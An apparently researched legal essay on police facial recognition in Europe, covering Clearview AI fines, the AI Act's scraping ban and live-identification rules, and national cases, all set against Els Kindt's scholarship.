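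Kindt's treatment of protest softens somewhat. Prior authorisation is a case-by-case assessment, and the brief does not exempt the essence of any right from it. The two positions are compatible only if the law defining the permissible cases excludes peaceful demonstrations. Kindt does not say whether it should.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is a private company that assembled a police search tool without any government deciding to build one. Its software searches the web for pictures of faces, copies them and turns the faces into templates. The company sells access to the collection. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that Clearview advertised more than three billion images, a figure that later passed ten billion. An officer uploads a photograph and receives links to the pages where similar faces appear. This is retrospective identification using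 a database that includes a large part of the internet's users.

The best account of a European police force using Clearview AI comes from a Belgian parliamentary hearing, which Chanson (2022) reported in *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière*. Two federal investigators first tried Clearview in October 2019, at a Europol task force on child abuse, and kept using it until the company closed their accounts in February 2020. The federal police ran 78 searches in all, with no useful result for Belgian investigations.

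When the oversight body asked in March 2020 whether the police used facial recognition, the police said they knew of no such use. The investigators' directorate had been told in writing in November 2019, but the truth came out only after a press report in August 2021. The oversight body considered the searches unlawful but objected even more to the concealment. The case shows a weakness in Kindt's proposals, because an expert body can review only the uses it hears about.

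Privacy International and three other groups filed complaints against Clearview AI in five countries in May 2021. Regulators in those countries, and later in the Netherlands, ruled against the company.

| Country | Decision on Clearview |
|---|---|
| France | Order to stop and delete data (2021), fine of €20 million (2022), further €5.2 million for non-compliance (2023) |
| Italy | Fine of €20 million (2022) |
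| United Kingdom | Fine of about £7.55 million (2022), still in dispute |
| Greece | Fine of €20 million (2022) |
| Austria | Processing unlawful, no fine (2023) |
| Netherlands | Fine of €30.5 million (2024) |

Biometric Update's *Researcher explores Clearview facial recognition, GDPR allegations and enforcement* summarises an analysis by Jasserand, who concluded that Clearview was violating the GDPR but that the decisions against it were unenforceable. The company has no presence in the countries that fined it. The United States has no federal law on recognising foreign judgments, so recognition is left to the individual states. Their courts require a judgment to be final, and the European decisions at that time were interim or open to appeal. An American court could also refuse recognition on grounds of public policy.

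A tribunal quashed Clearview's British fine in 2023, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law applies to the company, even though its clients are foreign law enforcement agencies. The case then went back to the lower tribunal. Also in October 2025, the Austrian privacy group NOYB filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, hoping that personal liability would work where fines had not. As of 2026, there is little public sign that the EU fines have changed the company's conduct.

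In 2020 Kindt cited Clearview to warn about collections of pictures that get no special protection because they fall outside the definition of biometric data. The regulators' decisions weaken this argument somewhat. According to Jasserand's analysis, Clearview had no legal ground even for collecting the photographs, so the ordinary rules already prohibited this, whether or not the pictures were biometric data. Enforcement of those rules failed, and a better definition would not have fixed that.

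Kindt returned to the case in 2025, writing that Clearview had licensed its technology to police across the EU "while not respecting the rule of law". The Belgian case supports this claim. Investigators there searched a vast private database with no law that allowed it, and their force then denied doing so to its oversight body.

### The ban on untargeted scraping

The AI Act now prohibits the method Clearview used to build its database. Article 5(1)(e) forbids selling, putting into service or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. (Kindt's 2025 text labels the provision 5.1(d), which concerns predictions that a person will commit a crime.) The ban has applied to companies and public bodies since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever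 is higher.

The ban applies when someone collects the images, before any search. In 2020, Kindt had asked for protection at this stage, and legislators provided it with this ban without changing the rule that raw images are not biometric data.

The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, so it does not apply to a tool that collects pictures of one particular suspect. It may also not apply to a police force that only searches a database someone else has scraped, because the force neither creates nor expands the database, though it would still have to meet the Directive's test of strict necessity. The ban also does not cover the portraits that governments collect for passports and identity cards.

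## 2021 to 2026: the AI Act and live facial recognition by police

The scraping ban was added to the AI Act late, but live facial recognition was disputed from the start. Menéndez González and Mobilio (2025), in *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, recall that the European Commission suggested a possible moratorium in a leaked draft of its 2020 White Paper on AI. In the published version, the Commission asked only for a broad debate. In April 2021 it proposed a ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions.

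Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban that would have applied "in any context", covering shops and stadiums as well as the police, and voices and gait as well as faces. Biometric Update's *Ban biometrics from public spaces, EU data protection authorities recommend* quotes the heads of the two bodies, who warned of "the end of anonymity in those places" and thought that live facial recognition might call the essence of fundamental rights into question.

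That last point is very important because the Charter protects the essence of a right absolutely. On that view, even a search for a terrorist could be unlawful. The Commission's proposal makes sense only if a short, targeted search leaves the essence intact. Kindt had raised the same concern in 2020, but she did not claim that every live camera in a public place affects the essence of a right.

The European Parliament backed a full ban in June 2023. Negotiators abandoned it that December after three days of talks, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Parliament had more success on other AI practices. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) traces the rules on scraping, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing to Parliament's amendments.

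### What Article 5(1)(h) bans

In 2024, Kindt and Jasserand wrote a commentary on Article 5, which lists the practices the Act prohibits. Each then wrote a study on Article 5 for the Commission. Jasserand's covered the ban on police use of live facial recognition and its exceptions, while Kindt's, dated 24 January 2025, covered the authorisation procedure and four other prohibitions. The Commission issued its own guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025. Kindt gives her own account in the 2025 article for the IEEE Biometrics Council's newsletter, not in these guidelines.

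The ban in Article 5(1)(h) has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers only the use of live systems, so companies may still sell them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, under which a case must meet four conditions:

- The system identifies people remotely, without their active involvement. A passport gate does not count.
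- It works in real time, "without a significant delay". Short delays still count, so the police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the Act does not say how long a significant delay is.
- The place is open to an undetermined number of people. It may be private property or require a ticket, so stations, shopping centres and stadiums all qualify.
- The purpose is law enforcement, by the police or on their behalf. A football club that scans faces for its own reasons falls outside the ban, but one that does so for the police falls within it.

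The Act does not apply at all to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security.

Police may use live facial recognition only where this is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

1. To search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
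3. To locate or identify someone suspected of a serious offence on the Act's list, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

### From national law to deployment

Kindt stresses that member states must "democratically decide" whether to allow any of these exceptions. The ban has no exceptions in a country unless its parliament passes a law allowing live use. That law must name the permitted aims and contain "specific and sufficient safeguards" for assessing strict necessity and proportionality.

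Police cannot derive the power to use live facial recognition from the AI Act itself or from an old law on cameras. This is close to what Kindt had asked for since 2013, and for live use it largely settles her argument with the Belgian legislature. But a national law can state an aim and still be vague about who may go on a watchlist, the defect that the Court of Appeal found in *Bridges*.

With a law in place, the police must take several more steps:

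1. They assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, what harm they face and how people will oversee the system.
2. They register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases they may do this afterwards, without undue delay.
3. They apply to a court or an independent administrative authority for permission for each use. The authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate and stays within strict limits of time, place and people.
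4. They notify the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, and the data protection authority of each use. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes its own annual report.

In an urgent case the police may start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines reserve this for cases where getting permission first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and delete the data and results, but this cannot undo a stop or an arrest they have already made.

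The police may not arrest someone, or make any other decision that harms them legally, based on the software's output alone. Future of Privacy Forum adds that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, the Act lets national law waive this check for the police where it would be disproportionate. The London trials suggest that such a check matters but may not be enough.

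Kindt's 2021 brief also proposed prior authorisation, and the fundamental rights assessment resembles the second of her two reviews. In 2025 she wrote that this assessment should complement the one required by data protection law. An amendment in July 2026 deleted the Act's wording to that effect. The police may now refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it into the fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, but the two reviews, which Kindt wants to keep separate, could end up with much the same text.

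### One suspect among 50,000 passengers

Suppose the police are looking for a man who robbed a shop at gunpoint. They have a good photograph of him and want to run live facial recognition for a day at a station that 50,000 passengers will use. The software wrongly reports a match for 0.1% of them, so the police can expect about 50 false alerts. If the man also walks past and the software recognises him, about one alert in 51, or 2%, will be correct.

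The plan fails on legality if the country has not passed a law on live use, or if its law allows only searches for missing people or does not list armed robbery among the offences. The police also could not add 500 other wanted people to the watchlist, because they may use the system for this purpose only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual".

Whether scanning is necessary depends on what the police know. If they chose the station only because it is busy, they have little reason to expect the man there. If a witness has said that he takes a train at eight on Fridays, two hours of scanning at one entrance might be strictly necessary, but a whole day would not be. If detectives have his address, they can wait for him there without scanning passengers' faces.

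Even if the cameras offer the only realistic chance of finding him, the plan may be disproportionate, because the system scans nearly 50,000 people who have nothing to do with the robbery. If officers reject 45 of the 50 false alerts after comparing the pictures, they stop five innocent passengers; if they trust the software, they could stop all 50. An authority might accept this to catch a man who has threatened to shoot someone tomorrow, but not one who committed a single robbery five years ago.

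### Recorded images and private cameras

The ban does not cover retrospective identification, which the Act classifies as high-risk. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, the police must request permission beforehand or within 48 hours. Either a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review may grant permission. The Act does not require that authority to be independent, although it does for live use.

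The police need no permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. This probably includes a very common kind of search, in which detectives use footage of a robbery to identify the robber. The Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person. The police must record each use in the case file and submit annual reports.

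Menéndez González and Mobilio note that people traditionally consider live use more dangerous because it allows mass surveillance, while retrospective use is usually targeted. The difference is smaller at a demonstration, where police can film the crowd in the afternoon and identify people in the evening. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) concludes that the Act failed to ban live identification effectively and still allows broad use. That seems too harsh on the rules for live use, which are demanding, but fair about how much the Act leaves outside the ban.

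EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that retrospective police use is banned in practice until states update their national laws to meet the Act's conditions. This is a doubtful reading of the Act, which requires a specific national law for live use but has no similar clause for retrospective use. The argument is stronger under the Law Enforcement Directive, which requires a legal basis for all police processing.

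Kindt also points out that the Act does not ban live identification by private companies, or by public bodies for purposes other than law enforcement. Such use is in principle high-risk, and the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data still apply. She says that a city council that installs remote identification in public places for public security, for example, must assess the impact on fundamental rights. But if national law has given the council police-like powers to protect public security, the council counts as a law enforcement authority and the ban applies.

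Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data and test for accuracy, and users must provide human oversight. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The July 2026 amendment set these dates, which replace the 2 August 2027 date given in Kindt's article. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas with the December 2027 date. The Act's limits on retrospective police searches are part of the high-risk duties, so they are delayed too.

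### A second definition of biometric data

The AI Act defines biometric data almost as the GDPR does, but it drops the condition that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. The Council proposed this change in November 2022. Parliament preferred to keep the GDPR definition and add a second category, "biometrics-based data". Kindt explains that the broader definition is used to regulate systems that infer emotions or sort people into categories, since such systems need not identify anyone.

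The change makes little difference for police cameras, because the Act defines remote identification separately. The phrase "specific technical processing" remains, so the gap for stored footage that Kindt described in 2020 remains too.

In their 2024 chapter, Sumer, Kindt and colleagues call the AI Act's new definition more comprehensive but warn that it could add to the confusion. According to the Act, its definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's, but the two differ and both may apply to the same facial image. The chapter recommends dedicated legislation with one harmonised definition.

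The Act does address another of Kindt's complaints, that the law treats verification and identification alike. It does not classify a system as high-risk if the system's sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be.

### Belgium, Italy, Hungary and Austria

After the Commission published its guidelines, Rosamunde Van Brakel wrote in the newspaper *De Standaard* that Belgium had yet to have a serious debate about facial recognition for security. She worries less about the first search for a terrorist than that, once a national law exists, the police could install cameras widely and later governments could find new uses for them. The leftover snapshots at Brussels Airport make this worry plausible.

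Italy permitted facial recognition in 2026. Silini (2026) mentions this as a recent development in *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung*, an article on the Swiss federal police's plans to use the technology from 2027. If the permission extends to live use by police, Italian law must specify which of the three objectives and which offences it covers.

Hungary amended its laws in March 2025 to increase biometric surveillance at Pride events. Kindt mentions this only in an endnote to her remark that the definitions of live and retrospective identification "may still evoke discussions". She cites a blog post in which four civil liberties groups, one of them Hungarian, argue that the new laws violate the AI Act, but she does not say whether she agrees.

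The definitions of real-time and retrospective use could decide whether the ban applies. If the police identify people as they march past, it does, and no exception covers someone whose only offence is attending a forbidden march. If the police film the march and identify people the next day, this is probably retrospective use, for which the Act's limits do not yet apply. The marchers would then have to rely on the Directive and on *Glukhin*, in which the Strasbourg court ruled for a peaceful protester. A fine that arrives a week later may deter people from attending as much as an arrest on the spot.

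An Austrian case shows that the older law can still have a large effect. In March 2023 the police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later compared the picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because he had committed no crime. He learned of the search only when he asked to see his data. epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed his complaint, reported the outcome in July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

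The regulator found the search unlawful. The police had relied on a general power to compare identification data, which parliament originally enacted for fingerprint records and does not mention facial recognition. They also pointed to their internal safeguards, but the regulator agreed with the complaint that safeguards must be in the law itself. This is almost exactly Kindt's argument from *Kruslin* and the Belgian camera law, though the account does not mention her work.

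epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 that relied only on this power lacked a valid legal basis. The conclusion follows from the regulator's reasoning, although the decision itself concerns one complaint. The AI Act's authorisation rule might not have helped the man, because the police could have called the search an initial identification of a suspect.

### Regulated use or a full ban

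Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argued against a complete ban while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In *Policing Facial Recognition* (2025), Gikay bases the case for regulated use on London, where the Metropolitan Police made more than 1,000 arrests with live facial recognition between January 2024 and August 2025. From January to August 2025, the system misidentified eight people, and none of these errors led to an arrest. This is a large improvement on the trials of 2016 to 2019, and it suggests that the 0.1% in the station example is high for a modern system.

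Gikay also relies on a 2023 audit in which the National Physical Laboratory placed 400 volunteers in an estimated crowd of 130,000 and counted false matches at different thresholds.

| Match threshold | False matches, Black people | False matches, white people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The police use a threshold of 0.64, and Gikay concludes that bias at this setting is acceptably low. Fussey and Murray object that a test that produced no errors cannot show how errors are distributed. Gikay replies that the disparity declined steadily as the threshold rose. The number of errors did decline, but at 0.58 and 0.60 every false match in the comparison still involved a Black person. The audit therefore supports using a high threshold to make errors rare, but it does not show that the remaining errors would be spread evenly across racial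 groups.

Gikay notes that about two million people attended the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 despite the cameras. This is decent evidence against a large deterrent effect on festival attendance, though it cannot show who stayed at home. Gikay accepts that surveillance may well deter people from political protests, the case that worries Kindt most.

The civil society case for a ban depends less on error rates. A perfectly accurate system would still end anonymity in a public square and identify protesters more reliably than an inaccurate one. EDRi therefore urges campaigners to use the freedom the Act leaves to member states, which can refuse all three exceptions, extend the ban to private companies and other public bodies, and restrict or prohibit retrospective use.

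Kindt's writings fall between these positions, somewhat closer to the campaigners. Like Gikay, she accepts that the police may sometimes use live facial recognition. But she starts from a prohibition and wants a precise law before any deployment, whereas London's police gained their experience without a specific act of parliament. Good accuracy figures would help show that police use is proportionate, but they would not replace the law she requires. In the 2025 article, Kindt takes no position on whether states should allow the exceptions, but she wrote it as lecture notes for engineers, so little can be inferred about her own preference.

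The Act does less about demonstrations than Kindt asked for in 2020. Article 5 has no special rule for them, so an authority may approve live facial recognition at a march if one of the three exceptions applies. A state that shares her concern would have to exclude marches in its own law, which the Act allows.
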